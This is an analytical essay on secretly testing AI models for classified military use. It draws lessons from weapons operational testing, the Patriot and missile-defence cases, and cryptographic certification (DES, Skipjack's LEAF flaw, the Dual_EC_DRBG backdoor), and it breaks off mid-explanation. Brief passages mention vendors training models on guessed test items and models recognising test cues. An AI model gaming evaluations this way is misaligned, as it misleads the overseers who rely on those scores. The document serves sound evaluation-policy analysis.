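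Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in conditions such as bad weather. These figures are old and cover only image recognition, which is part of what Maven does, but they show how much the overall score depends on the mix of conditions. Suppose a fifth of the test images came from bad conditions and the system got 30% of those right. To reach 60% overall, it would have needed to get 67.5% of the others right. On a mission where half the images come from bad conditions, the same system would score about 49%.

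### Passing the secret test and failing the job

A classified test can use real reports and equipment, so it should predict a model's performance in classified use better than a public test does. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model with prompts that imitate real work, and compare its answers with those of people and baseline models. But someone has to guess in advance what that work will be. The Pentagon now insists on contracts that allow all lawful uses, and nobody can write test questions for all of them. Anthropic says it has never tested Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance, the two uses it refused to allow.

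Even a test based on a good guess about how the model will be used can miss rare errors. A model that makes a serious mistake on one prompt in 1,000 has a 61% chance of completing a 500-item test without making one (0.999⁵⁰⁰). On a network that handles 20,000 prompts a day, the same model will make about 20 serious mistakes a day.

The documents in test items also tend to be correct. If the leaked accounts of Minab are right, outdated data were part of the problem there. A model that summarises a database faithfully will pass a summarising test but repeat the database's errors in real use. To catch this, the evaluator would have to include outdated records in the test and give the model credit for questioning them.

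The test also usually leaves out the person who reads the answer. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who ran Project Maven, which produced the system, worries that officers will use the time AI saves them to make more decisions instead of better ones. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, though many teams were presumably working in parallel, so each had longer to check a target. A test without time pressure or tired officers won't show how many bad suggestions people accept.

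### Getting failures back to the vendor

The agency can start by keeping its own log of failures on the classified network. Each entry would give the model version, the kind of task, the data and tools the model was using, what went wrong, and whether someone caught the mistake before acting on it. Where the system erases sessions, analysts need a way to copy a bad one into the log first. Someone with permission to see entries from different offices then has to read the log, because five offices may each record the same odd mistake without realising that the others have seen it. That person shouldn't work for the programme that bought the model. Such staff may be hard to find, since the Pentagon has sharply cut back its testing of major weapons and its assessment of harm to civilians, according to the Brennan Center.

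The agency can use the log to write failure reports that contain no secrets, at whatever level of the ladder of disclosure security allows. For the two ships, it could write that the model merges records with similar names in long summaries, and attach invented insurance files that cause the same mistake. The vendor wouldn't learn which port the analyst was watching, or that it was a port at all. Numbers need a little more care because a sudden jump in complaints about one language could reveal a new operation. The agency might round its totals and send them months late.

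Model errors are easier to report from GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work, which German says has had more than a million users. An error that affects an analyst's classified work will often affect a clerk's unclassified work too, and the Pentagon could report the clerk's case without revealing an operation.

Cleared vendor staff can look at the original failure and help write the harmless copy. There will be few of them, and their access depends on the company staying on good terms with the government, as Anthropic's experience showed. If the contract let these staff report any failure they saw but gave them no say over operations, that would probably ease the Pentagon's fear of a veto.

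The agency should repeat its tests after each update and after any change to the database or tools, since these can change the answers even if the model is the same. Adding logged failures to the test will gradually make it more like the job. Comparing the old and new versions item by item also helps. Suppose that, out of 2,000 items, the new version passes 12 that the old one failed and fails 30 that the old one passed. Its score drops by only 0.9 points, which looks like noise if both versions score around 90%. But if the update made no difference, the 42 changed items should split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 12 would happen less than 1% of the time. Someone should read those 30 answers before the new version goes onto the network.

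## What classified weapons testing shows

Weapons makers have worked with partly secret test results for decades. Congress wrote many of the American testing rules after soldiers received weapons that didn't work. The M16 rifle malfunctioned in Vietnam, and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed its tests. In 1983 the Senate voted 91 to 5 to create an independent testing office in the Pentagon, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026).

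### Developmental and operational tests

In a developmental test, government and contractor engineers check whether a design meets its specifications and fix the problems they find. In an operational test, testers try the weapon in the field under realistic combat conditions to learn whether it is effective, meaning that it does its job, and suitable, meaning that troops can keep it working. A radio might pass every check on an engineer's bench and still fail an operational test because soldiers wearing gloves can't turn the knob.

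The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees the operational tests. Both the director and the office are called DOT&E. Under the U.S. Code's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, the president appoints a civilian to the post with the Senate's consent and without regard to party. The president can dismiss the director but has to tell Congress why. The director can take concerns directly to the Secretary of Defense without anyone else's approval.

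Section 4171 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10* sets out the procedure for a major weapon:

1. The director approves the test plan and its funding in writing before operational testing begins, and decides how many copies of the weapon the testers need.
2. The testers try the real equipment. Computer modelling or a review of documents doesn't count by itself.
3. The director reports on whether the test was adequate and whether its results confirm that the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. Congress gets the report "in precisely the same form" as the Secretary.
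4. The Pentagon may not make its final decision to go beyond low-rate production until Congress has the report.

The director has no veto, so once the report is submitted, the Pentagon can buy a weapon that the director has called ineffective. It can also start using a weapon before the report is ready, in which case the director has to report as soon as practicable.

The contractor's employees may not help conduct the operational test, except in jobs that the Pentagon plans to give them in combat. If company technicians will maintain a radar in a war zone, they may maintain it in the test. Without this rule, a company engineer could quietly fix faults during the test that troops would face in combat. A company that helped develop the weapon also may not help set the criteria for collecting data or judging performance. The director can't hire such a company as an adviser on the test without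 issuing a written waiver, which the Pentagon's Inspector General reviews.

### How faults get back to the contractor

Contractors learn about many faults in developmental tests, where their own engineers are present. After an operational test, the findings go through the government's programme manager. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the law, the armed services must give the director access to test records, and safety problems must reach the programme manager quickly. The manager can show classified details to the contractor's cleared staff. The director's reports also recommend repairs.

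Much about these tests can be published. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) counts 43 reports in the fiscal year, including a classified assessment of the missile defence system. The public summary omits that assessment's contents but gives totals for the weapons the office judged.

| Finding | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2016–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | 4 of 11 (36%) | 89 of 167 (53%) |
| Suitable | 3 of 13 (23%) | 77 of 159 (48%) |
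| Survivable | 6 of 12 (50%) | 40 of 132 (30%) |

The 2025 numbers are so small that the differences may be due to chance. The office also reviewed the testing itself in 26 evaluations and found it adequate in 16, partly adequate in 6 and inadequate in 4. An enemy learns very little from these totals. Reasons for the lower ratings included too little data, poor simulations, and test versions that differed from what the troops would get.

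An AI evaluator could publish the same sort of count, but it would have to be careful because there are only a handful of vendors. If it announced that one of three models had failed in a given month, readers could probably guess which one.

### Restricted reports and a smaller office

When the director sends Congress a classified annual report, the law also requires an unclassified version. In December 2021 the acting director, Raymond O'Toole, defended a plan to move some unclassified information into a restricted edition for Pentagon and congressional staff. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon tester to restrict info on weapons programs, raising transparency concerns* (2021) reports that the Pentagon's lawyers had told him the plan was legal, but that he recognised Congress thought it went against the spirit of the law.

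Breaking Defense (2022) reported that the public edition that followed left out information on 22 programmes. Journalists later saw the restricted section on the F-35 fighter, and Breaking Defense (2022) found little in it that would surprise people who followed the programme closely. In December 2022 Congress changed the law to require a version that anyone may read. The next report, in January 2023, came out as a single public edition, according to Breaking Defense (2023).

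The Pentagon went further on 30 July 2026, when DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website, according to the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group. The department called this "a proactive measure designed to strengthen U.S. operational security posture". *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Defense News, 2026) reports that readers now need a military access card to open the collection. On 17 August, though, anyone who knew a file's address could still download it, and POGO has published copies. POGO also points to another law, which requires the Pentagon to post its reports to Congress on a public website.

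By then the office had shrunk. In May 2025 Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered it cut to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) quotes his explanation that a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions". Sources disagree about the size of the cut. A table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. Warren's letter cites the same audit for a fall from 126 posts to 30, so the 89 and the 126 probably count different things.

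The number of programmes the office oversees also fell, from 265 to 173. Some had ended or merged with others, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). But staff told GAO that they now had to cover kinds of warfare they knew little about.

The cuts hurt classified work in particular. Warren's letter, which quotes the audit, says that staff lost access to the central store of test data for about two months because the contractor that managed it lost its role. They also had less access to the secure rooms for reading classified material. The director's legal independence is much less useful when staff can't reach the data. GAO asks whether Congress needs to explicitly require the office to oversee classified programmes, which suggests that the current duty is unclear. In December 2025 Congress ordered the Pentagon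 to request enough money for the office to do its job.

### Patriot in the 1991 Gulf War

In early 1991 Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles at Saudi Arabia and Israel, and crews tried to stop them with the Patriot, an American air-defence missile. That February, President George H. W. Bush said Patriots had intercepted 41 of the 42 Scuds they engaged. At a congressional hearing in April 1992, Brigadier General Robert Drolet explained that "intercepted" meant only that a Patriot and a Scud had crossed paths in the sky.

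The Army itself claimed lower success rates, which it kept revising. It first claimed success against about 80% of the Scuds in Saudi Arabia and 50% of those in Israel, or roughly 70% overall. Government auditors told Congress that the evidence didn't support the 70% figure. In April 1992 the Army reduced its claims to about 70% in Saudi Arabia and 40% in Israel.

One critical analysis assumed there were 46 engagements. With that total, the new rates come to about 27 successes, or 59%. The Army said Patriot destroyed the warhead in 52% of engagements, or about 24, and pushed the Scud off course or weakened the explosion in the other three or so successes.

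That September, GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) reported strong evidence that a Patriot had destroyed its target in about 9% of engagements, or about 4 of 46. A disabled Scud with Patriot fragments in it counted as strong evidence. Another 16%, or about 7, had weaker support, such as radar data showing that a Patriot had come close. The combined total of about 11 is fewer than half of the 24 engagements in which the Army claimed to have destroyed the warhead.

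Patriot's success rate against Scuds may have been much higher than 9%, but the Army hadn't collected the data needed to measure it.

Hildreth (1992), a defence specialist at the Congressional Research Service, listed security classification among the general issues in judging the Army's assessment. But some data had never been recorded, so more openness wouldn't have supplied them. A team of nine officials from the Patriot programme office and related organisations did the scoring, so it wasn't independent.

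The scoring also lacked a comparison group. Some Scuds that no Patriot had engaged broke up by themselves and landed as duds, so a broken Scud with an unexploded warhead wasn't good evidence of a hit. A hacking test can go wrong in the same way if the evaluator doesn't check how often the target system crashes when nobody is attacking it.

Theodore Postol, an MIT professor, challenged the Army from outside. He relied heavily on 140 videos shot by television crews and concluded that Patriot hadn't destroyed any Scud warheads. Congressman Frank Horton asked the auditors to check whether such videos could prove this (GAO 1992). Experts from universities, industry and government told them that the videos were unreliable, partly because the pictures were poor and showed no depth (GAO 1992).

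The Scuds' speed also limited what video could show. If a camera records 30 frames a second and a Scud is falling at 2 kilometres a second, the Scud moves about 67 metres between frames, and a hit could easily happen in that gap. Video still had some value because it could show a Scud exploding on the ground after a supposed kill. But it couldn't support a claim as strong as Postol's, and the Army's evidence didn't support the Army's claims either.

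The worst Patriot failure of the Gulf War came on 25 February 1991, when a Scud hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to the software that tracked incoming missiles.

The computer counted time in tenths of a second. It couldn't store a tenth exactly in binary, and its approximation was too small by about 0.000000095 seconds. The battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours, or 3.6 million tenths of a second, so its clock was wrong by about 0.34 seconds. A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time, so the radar searched in the wrong place.

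Israeli data had alerted the Army to a loss of accuracy two weeks before the attack. Programmers wrote a correction, but it didn't reach Dhahran until the day after. In this case the secret results did get back to the people who could fix the fault, but not fast enough.

### The missile-defence test of June 1997

An attacker can release balloons or other decoys alongside a real warhead, and a defence that can't tell them apart will waste its interceptors. In June 1997 the Pentagon studied this problem in a test called IFT-1A, flying an infrared sensor past a mock warhead and a set of decoys in space without trying to hit anything. Boeing was the main contractor, and its subcontractor TRW had written the software that was supposed to pick out the warhead.

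At a briefing soon afterwards, the Pentagon gave the test a preliminary rating of "solid success", based on a report written within 48 hours, while the detailed analysis was still under way. According to GAO's *Missile Defense* (2002), Boeing and TRW reported that the flight had met its main objectives, though they had noticed some abnormalities in the sensor.

The auditors' reports in 2002 made the result look much weaker. According to Fox News' *GAO*, an account of their findings, the contractors had analysed only about 12 of more than 60 seconds of data, partly because the sensor had malfunctioned. Towards the end of the flight, the software began to mistake a decoy for the warhead. The contractors left those data out of their analysis and still described the sensor's performance as excellent.

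A buyer needs to know about the seconds in which the software picked the wrong object, even if there may be good reasons to leave out data from a faulty sensor. Leaving those seconds out is a mistake, and an AI evaluator would make a similar one by scoring a model only on the part of a long task before it started to go wrong.

The case came to light when Nira Schwartz, an engineer whom TRW had fired, sued the company and alleged that it had faked work on the project. Her lawsuit led to a series of official inquiries. An engineering team reviewed the test for the government but didn't verify that the data were accurate or that the software could tell a warhead from a decoy. The Missile Defense Agency nevertheless used the team's review to dismiss the allegations of fraud. A second GAO audit, also titled *Missile Defense* (2002), covers the allegations, the steps taken to keep that review independent,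 and the Justice Department's decision not to join Schwartz's suit.

The auditors didn't find fraud. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Antimissile Test Report Faulted*, they thought the contractors' reports, taken together, conveyed the results and the limitations, but they objected to vague, favourable wording. The Pentagon and the contractors replied that this no longer mattered because the government had since chosen a different design.

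It took almost five years, a lawsuit and congressional auditors for the public to learn how little data lay behind the "solid success". The first review had failed because its members worked from the contractors' data without checking them. A cleared team that rescores an AI test from the vendor's summary could make the same mistake.

### The A-12 and knowledge the contractors couldn't discuss

*Supreme Court Decides General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011), a note by the law firm Faegre Drinker, describes a $4.8 billion fixed-price contract that the Navy gave General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas in 1988. The companies were to develop the A-12, an attack aircraft that would be hard to see on radar. By December 1990 the work was almost two years late. The Navy cancelled the contract in January 1991, said the companies had defaulted, and demanded about $1.35 billion back.

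*State Secrets and Today's Supreme Court Decision* (Chesney, 2011) explains that the companies argued they had fallen behind because the government hadn't shared what it already knew about stealth technology. Lawyers call this the superior-knowledge defence. Roughly, if a government knows something vital to a job and knows that its contractor doesn't, it can't stay silent and then blame the contractor for failing.

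To judge that defence, a court would need to know what the government knew, and much of that was secret. The government invoked the state-secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence from a case when disclosure would endanger national security. The trial court concluded that it couldn't decide the question because the privilege kept out too many of the facts, even though the companies had made a plausible case with unclassified evidence. It then ruled that the companies had defaulted, and an appeals court agreed.

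In *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected that outcome. It held that when secrecy prevents a court from judging a plausible defence, the court should leave both sides where they were on the day they filed suit. The government couldn't recover its $1.35 billion, and the companies couldn't collect the $1.2 billion that a lower court had once awarded them. The justices didn't decide whether the government had withheld anything important. The dispute ended with a settlement in 2014, 23 years after the cancellation.

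The effect of this seemingly neutral ruling depends on who has the money when the case starts. Here the companies had already received it, but a contractor that the government hadn't yet paid would have been left with nothing. In *General Dynamics Corporation v. United States*, Spiers calls the decision an unnecessary distortion of the privilege.

An AI vendor that fails a secret test could find itself in a similar position. If it claimed that the government had withheld information the vendor needed to fix its model, a court might well refuse to consider the claim, and the model would remain unreleased. Executive Order 14409 gives the vendor no enforceable rights either. A vendor that wants a right to know what its model got wrong would be wise to get that right written into the contract before the test.

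### Rival weapons laboratories

Scientists who design nuclear warheads can't publish their designs for outsiders to check, so the United States relied partly on competition. During the Cold War, teams from the Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore laboratories competed to design new warheads, each with support from a separate branch of Sandia National Laboratories (National Academies, *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories*, 2015). A nuclear explosion was then the final test of a design.

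The United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992. The National Academies explain that the weapons laboratories have since had to rely much more on expert review, both within and between laboratories. Los Alamos and Livermore staff have the clearances and computer programs to examine each other's work, and decades of rivalry give them a reason to do so thoroughly. Federal law also requires the laboratories to use "red teams", groups of experts who challenge the yearly assessments of the stockpile.

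The National Academies' committee found that this peer review was robust but design competition was not, and it recommended that the National Nuclear Security Administration start holding competitions again. Competition matters because a reviewer who only reads other people's designs may slowly lose the skill of making one. The agency that runs the laboratories also sponsored the study, which is a reason for a little caution about the favourable finding on peer review.

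Classified weapons testing is the best working example of having rivals with security clearances check each other's work in place of public replication, but it depends on conditions that AI testing mostly lacks. The government has paid for two complete design laboratories for over 70 years, and the laboratories could check their calculations against the results of more than a thousand nuclear tests. Two AI evaluators who disagree about whether a model could break into a power grid have no comparable record of real attacks to settle the question.

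### What an enemy gains from a published weakness

The case for keeping weapon test results secret is strongest when they reveal specific faults. If testers find that a ship's radar loses small drones against a particular background, the Navy might need ten years to refit every ship, and until then an enemy could learn how to approach from a published report. A published account of IFT-1A that described exactly which decoy had fooled the software would have helped anyone building decoys.

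In wartime, secrecy can also keep the enemy from improving its attacks. An Iraqi commander who knew which Scuds had got past the Patriots, and from which direction, could have aimed the next ones better. That risk justified silence during the war but not an inflated success rate, and it was a poor reason for leaving Congress unsure of the results a year later.

A Pentagon official gave Federal News Network a newer argument for taking down the annual reports, according to Defense News. The official said enemies could use AI to combine many small facts into a detailed profile of American weaknesses. This argument deserves to be taken seriously because US classification rules already cover such collections of facts, and AI makes them much easier to assemble.

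Security is a weak reason to remove old reports, because any foreign intelligence service that wanted them has had years to download them, and most of the files were still available in August. It is a stronger reason to withhold future reports, but officials could still leave out the revealing details and keep the verdicts. Taxpayers can learn a lot from a verdict such as "this test was inadequate" without it giving an enemy much useful information.

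When an AI model runs on the vendor's own servers, the vendor can repair a bypass in days, so publishing the details afterwards does less harm than it would with a ship's radar.

### How much of this AI testing has

Weapons testers have a written requirement, an office that Congress created, contractors with cleared staff, and equipment that changes slowly. Of these, the secret hacking tests under Executive Order 14409 have only a partial written requirement and some contractors with cleared staff.

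| Feature | Major weapon | AI model under Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Set in advance and known to the contractor | A classified threshold, which officials may share |
| Office | DOT&E, with a director whom the Senate confirms | No office created by law, and the NSA's director sets the threshold |
| Reports to Congress | The same report that the Secretary gets | None required by section 3 of the order |
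| Effect on release | Full production waits for the report | A voluntary review of up to 30 days |
| Cleared contractor staff | Routine | Some, at a few companies |
| Pace of change | Years between major versions | Weeks or months |

The threshold is also an unusual requirement because an AI vendor doesn't want its model to count as dangerous, whereas an aircraft maker tries to meet its targets. An agency that buys a model for its own classified work doesn't have this problem and could specify its requirements as usual.

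Congress could create an independent office for AI tests, but AI's pace of change is harder to deal with. A report on a fighter aircraft stays useful for years. On one day in September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI together released three new models, so a report that took a year to write would describe products that hardly anyone still used. DOT&E faces a milder version of this problem with weapons that depend on software. It plans to build diagnostics into them and use data from their whole working life, which seems a better approach for AI than one large test before release.

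The classified benchmark is also closer to a developmental test than to an operational one, because it measures what a model can do on set tasks. In an operational test, one group of moderately skilled hackers might use the model while another group works without it, and testers would compare how far each gets into a defended network. That would cost much more and be hard to fit into 30 days, but it would come closer to measuring what officials want to know.

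The ban on contractors in operational tests applies fairly well to AI models, including its exception. A vendor that hosts a public model on its own servers runs it for every customer, so letting the vendor run it during a test is realistic, although this shows the vendor the questions. On a classified network, the vendor's engineers shouldn't adjust the model during the test if they won't be there to do so afterwards.

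## What the certification of secret cryptography shows

The US government approves encryption equipment in two ways. The NSA certifies equipment for classified traffic against requirements that only manufacturers with security clearances see. For sensitive but unclassified data, NIST and a Canadian agency validate products that private laboratories have tested against a public standard, FIPS 140.

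### Two ways to approve encryption equipment

The NSA labels equipment it has certified for classified information "Type 1". The NSA (2009) lists ten steps for a company that wants to develop security products with it. The company fills in a questionnaire and, if there is a business case, sends a detailed proposal, which the agency reviews for its technology and its market. If the NSA accepts the product, it signs a legal agreement with the company, they both take part in a security evaluation, and the agency certifies the result. The NSA says it spends its limited resources on products that will give the government widely available, inexpensive secure communications. It can therefore turn away a sound product because no agency needs it.

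FIPS 140 validation has no such entrance test. It works roughly like this:

1. The maker connects its product to a NIST server, which sends inputs for each encryption algorithm and checks the outputs.
2. An accredited laboratory, which the maker hires, tests the whole product (the "module") against published requirements and reads its source code.
3. The laboratory sends its report, with a signed recommendation, to the Cryptographic Module Validation Program, which NIST runs with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security.
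4. The programme's reviewers send comments to the laboratory, which answers them with the maker's help.
5. The programme publishes a certificate.

| | NSA certification | FIPS 140 validation |
|---|---|---|
| Who can read the requirements | Cleared staff | Anyone |
| Who tests | The NSA, with the maker | A private laboratory, whose report the programme reviews |
| Who sees the design | The NSA and the maker's cleared staff | The maker, the laboratory and, in part, the programme |
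| How a maker learns why it failed | From the NSA's evaluators, through cleared staff | From the laboratory and the reviewers' comments |
| What the public learns | Usually only that the product has a certificate | The certificate, a description of the module's security and often its place in the queue |

The NSA's published steps don't include a written failure report. But the agency and the maker do the evaluation together, so cleared engineers can presumably hear about a fault in time to fix it. Under FIPS 140, the maker can look up the exact requirement it missed. Outsiders can follow a module's progress in NIST's *Modules In Process List*, which shows whether the programme, the laboratory or the maker has to act next. But they can't read the reviewers' comments, and a module that fails never gets a certificate.

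Both systems are slow. Figures for NSA certification are scarce, but Thales TCT, which sells encryption products, says it takes "years", compared with "months" for a newer commercial route. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* estimates that FIPS 140 validation takes 18 to 30 months and costs more than $200,000. The *FIPS 140 MIP entry* on sec-certs, a website that tracks certifications, shows that one Intel module spent 250 of 341 days waiting for a review to begin, then 50 in review and 40 with the laboratory, which had comments to answer.

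The cause seems to be a shortage of reviewers. According to Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP’s FIPS 140 Queue*, by February 2024 the programme had finished only 19 modules under the newest version of the standard, which it had been accepting since 2022. That month it began giving provisional approval to modules that had been queued since before 2024. Lawlor (2025), in slides for a test laboratory, counted 236 modules in process in September 2025, about 15 staff and seven validations in two months. At that pace, clearing the list would have taken more than five years. The programme planned to eliminate the queue by mid-2026 by reviewing some modules less fully, but sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026) still shows 217 modules in August, some of them waiting for a review to start.

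Publishing the requirements hasn't made validation fast. An AI evaluator with 30 days would need enough expert reviewers whether or not its test was secret.

The NSA also has a more public process for protecting some classified traffic. Under its Commercial Solutions for Classified programme, agencies protect secrets with layers of commercial products. Manufacturers build these products to published requirements and submit them for evaluation under Common Criteria, an international standard, according to the NSA's *CSfC Customer Handbook*. The NSA's *Commercial Solutions for Classified* (2017) explains that its customers increasingly need the most modern commercial technology immediately. The agency evidently decided that public requirements were good enough for some secrets, as long as one layer backs up another.

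### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who taught in Paris, published six requirements for military ciphers. One was that the system must not depend on secrecy, so that it could fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. Another was that users must be able to change the key whenever they liked. Cryptographers now use the term Kerckhoffs's principle for the idea that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key.

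An army that loses a cipher machine can keep using the others with new keys if their security depends only on the key. If it also depends on keeping the design secret, the army has to replace them all.

A design can follow the principle and still be kept secret. The NSA keeps many of its ciphers secret, but tries to make them strong enough to stay secure if they are disclosed. An AI evaluator can similarly ask whether its scores would still be meaningful if a vendor learned everything about the test except the items. If so, the evaluator loses little by publishing most of the method, and outsiders can look for faults in it.

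Comparing test items to cipher keys is useful, but the two differ in several ways. A key is random, so knowing how a cipher works doesn't help an attacker guess which key someone is using. Test items are written by people, so a vendor that knows the subject and the format can guess what many of them will look like and train its model on the guesses.

A computer can also make a new key in a fraction of a second, while an expert may need days to write and check a good hacking task. NIST's algorithm tests avoid this problem because a computer can generate as many inputs as needed and calculate the right outputs, so NIST doesn't have to hide a fixed set of questions. An AI evaluator could do something similar by building practice networks with randomly chosen flaws, though a program will probably produce less varied networks than real administrators do.

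A cryptographic key can be used without showing it to the enemy, whereas the model being tested sees every item. Cues that a model might use to recognize a test should therefore be kept secret like the key, even though they are part of the method.

### The Data Encryption Standard

IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in the early 1970s, with advice from the NSA, and it became a US standard in 1977. The government published the whole algorithm but not the reasons behind its design.

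DES encrypts 64 bits at a time in 16 rounds, using a 56-bit key. In each round, eight lookup tables called S-boxes each turn six bits into four. The tables are the only part of DES that isn't linear, and without them anyone could find the key by solving linear equations. Outsiders who studied the tables noticed that the numbers in them weren't random.

*Report of the Workshop on Cryptography in Support of Computer Security* (Branstad, Gait and Katzke, 1977) describes a meeting of 42 people in September 1976 to discuss the design. The designers said that random numbers would have been less secure. They also said that they had worked out their criteria independently, that these coincided with some classified ones, and that they had agreed not to publish them. One participant had found no weakness in the tables but thought their structure might resemble one that could hide a trap door. The designers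 replied that they had built no trap door and that 17 person-years of analysis had found none. Most participants accepted this, and the group supported the standard, though it agreed that published criteria would make independent checking easier.

The designers were telling the truth. Around 1990 two Israeli cryptographers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published a powerful attack called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and guesses how the difference will change from one round of encryption to the next. When enough guesses are right, the results reveal the key. Coppersmith (1994) disclosed in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that the IBM team had known about this attack since 1974 and had designed the tables to resist it.

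One of the secret criteria limits how often the attacker can guess right. Of the 32 possible pairs of inputs to a table with a given difference, at most 8 may produce the same output difference, so a guess about one table succeeds at most a quarter of the time. Other criteria spread the difference across an average of at least 1.6 tables per round, or about 19 tables over the 12 rounds that the attacker has to predict. If the guesses are independent, they all succeed at most once in 4¹⁹ attempts, or about once in 275 billion. The real attack is harder and needs more than 100 trillion chosen messages encrypted by the victim's own machine.

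Coppersmith was on the team, so he was defending his own work. But anyone can now test the tables against the criteria, and Biham and Shamir's results support him. He says that, after discussions with the NSA, IBM withheld the criteria because publishing them would have revealed an attack that worked on many other ciphers.

The real weakness of DES was its short key, which was public knowledge. According to an encyclopaedia article, *Data Encryption Standard*, the NSA tried to persuade IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. Estimates at the workshop for the cost of building a machine to try every key ranged from $20 million to $200 million. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built one for less than $250,000 and found a key in 56 hours. Critics of the key length had lost the argument in 1976, but they could support it with numbers,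 whereas nobody could make a comparable argument about the tables. Cautious users could also make up for the short key by encrypting their data more than once.

### Skipjack and the Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed an encryption chip called Clipper, which used a classified NSA cipher called Skipjack. The chip also gave the police a way to listen in. Before two chips could exchange data, they had to send each other a Law Enforcement Access Field (LEAF). It contained the key for that conversation, encrypted so that officials could recover it with help from two agencies that held the keys needed to decrypt it.

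The president promised to let respected outside experts examine the secret cipher, to answer suspicions about it. NIST invited 11, on condition that they obtained clearances and reported in public without revealing how the cipher worked. Six declined. The other five, who wrote *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993), met for three days in June and three in July, and worked separately in between. They didn't have time for an evaluation as large as the NSA's, so they mainly reviewed how the agency had designed the cipher and tried to break it. They also ran their own tests on an NSA supercomputer, with programming help from NSA staff.

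The five reviewers concluded that there was no significant risk of anyone breaking Skipjack by a method faster than trying its 80-bit keys one by one, and that its strength didn't depend on keeping the algorithm secret. Skipjack's keys were 24 bits longer than those of DES, so if the cost of computing halved every 18 months, it would be 36 years (24 × 1.5) before breaking Skipjack cost as little as breaking DES did in 1993. The reviewers deferred judgement on the rest of the system, including the LEAF, because parts of it were still being designed.

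Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, found a flaw in the LEAF within a year. Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, recalls that the NSA gave him a card containing a version of the chip and, to his surprise, agreed that he could publish what he found. The receiving chip could check a LEAF's 16-bit checksum, but not whether the encrypted key inside was real. A random block would pass that check once in 65,536 tries, so a user could have a chip test random blocks until one passed, then send it. The conversation would have Skipjack's full protection, but the police would find no usable key in the block. Blaze sent his paper to the NSA in April 1994, and someone leaked it to *The New York Times*, which put the story on its front page.

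Ferguson (1994), in *NIST responds to LEAF-blower*, circulated NIST's official reply, which accepted Blaze's arithmetic but said the designers had understood the weakness from the start. Industry had insisted on a block of no more than 128 bits. The key used 80 of those bits and the chip's serial number 32, which left 16. NIST also quoted Blaze's own remark that a 28-minute search was too slow for telephone calls. That defence was fair for telephones but less so for email, where a sender can wait. Sixteen more bits would have lengthened the search from 28 minutes to about three and a half years.

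If the designers did know, the episode reflects badly on how the government reported the review, because the public heard that experts had cleared the cipher when insiders had already accepted a weakness in another part of the system. The NSA deserves credit, though, for giving the card to Blaze, a sceptic. He needed no clearance and never saw the cipher, since he could learn enough by sending the card inputs and watching what it accepted. An unclassified twin test would let outsiders attack an AI evaluator's scoring program in much the same way.

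The government eventually gave up on Clipper, and in June 1998 the NSA declassified Skipjack. The Department of Defense's *Encryption Formulas Declassified* (1998) calls this the first such release in the agency's history and presents it as part of an effort to work with industry on affordable products. Crypto-Gram's *Declassifying Skipjack* argues instead that the NSA had to cover for a mistake. The military's new messaging system relied on cards that had to be tamper-resistant because some of the ciphers were secret.

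A day after the cipher appeared on NIST's website, outside cryptographers reported an attack on a version with 16 of the 32 rounds in *Initial Observations on the SkipJack Encryption Algorithm* (1998). A week later, Biham, Biryukov and colleagues (1998), in *Cryptanalysis of SkipJack-3XOR in 2^20 time using 2^9 chosen plaintexts*, broke a version that lacked 3 of the cipher's 320 XOR operations (an XOR combines two strings of bits). They needed 512 chosen messages and about a million steps. By 1999 cryptographers had an attack on 31 of the 32 rounds, though it was barely faster than trying every key.

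Nobody has published a practical attack on the full Skipjack cipher, so the five experts' verdict has held up. But the cipher's safety margin turned out to be thin, and the public version of their report did not indicate this.

### Dual_EC_DRBG

Encryption needs random numbers for its keys, and a computer usually makes them with a formula that stretches a small random seed into a long stream. NIST included one such formula, Dual_EC_DRBG, which the NSA had supplied, in a standard it published in 2006. Everything about the method was public except where two of its constants came from.

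The constants are P and Q, two points on an elliptic curve, a kind of curve whose points can be added together and so multiplied by whole numbers. The generator keeps a secret number *s*. At each step it calculates the point *s*Q and outputs most of that point's horizontal coordinate. It then calculates *s*P, and that point's horizontal coordinate becomes the next secret number. Suppose someone knows a number *e* for which P = *e*Q. That person can do the following:

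1. Collect one 30-byte output, which is a coordinate with 16 bits missing.
2. Try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits. About half of them give a point on the curve, and one of these is *s*Q.
3. Multiply each candidate by *e*. For the right one, *e*(*s*Q) = *s*(*e*Q) = *s*P, which gives the next secret number.
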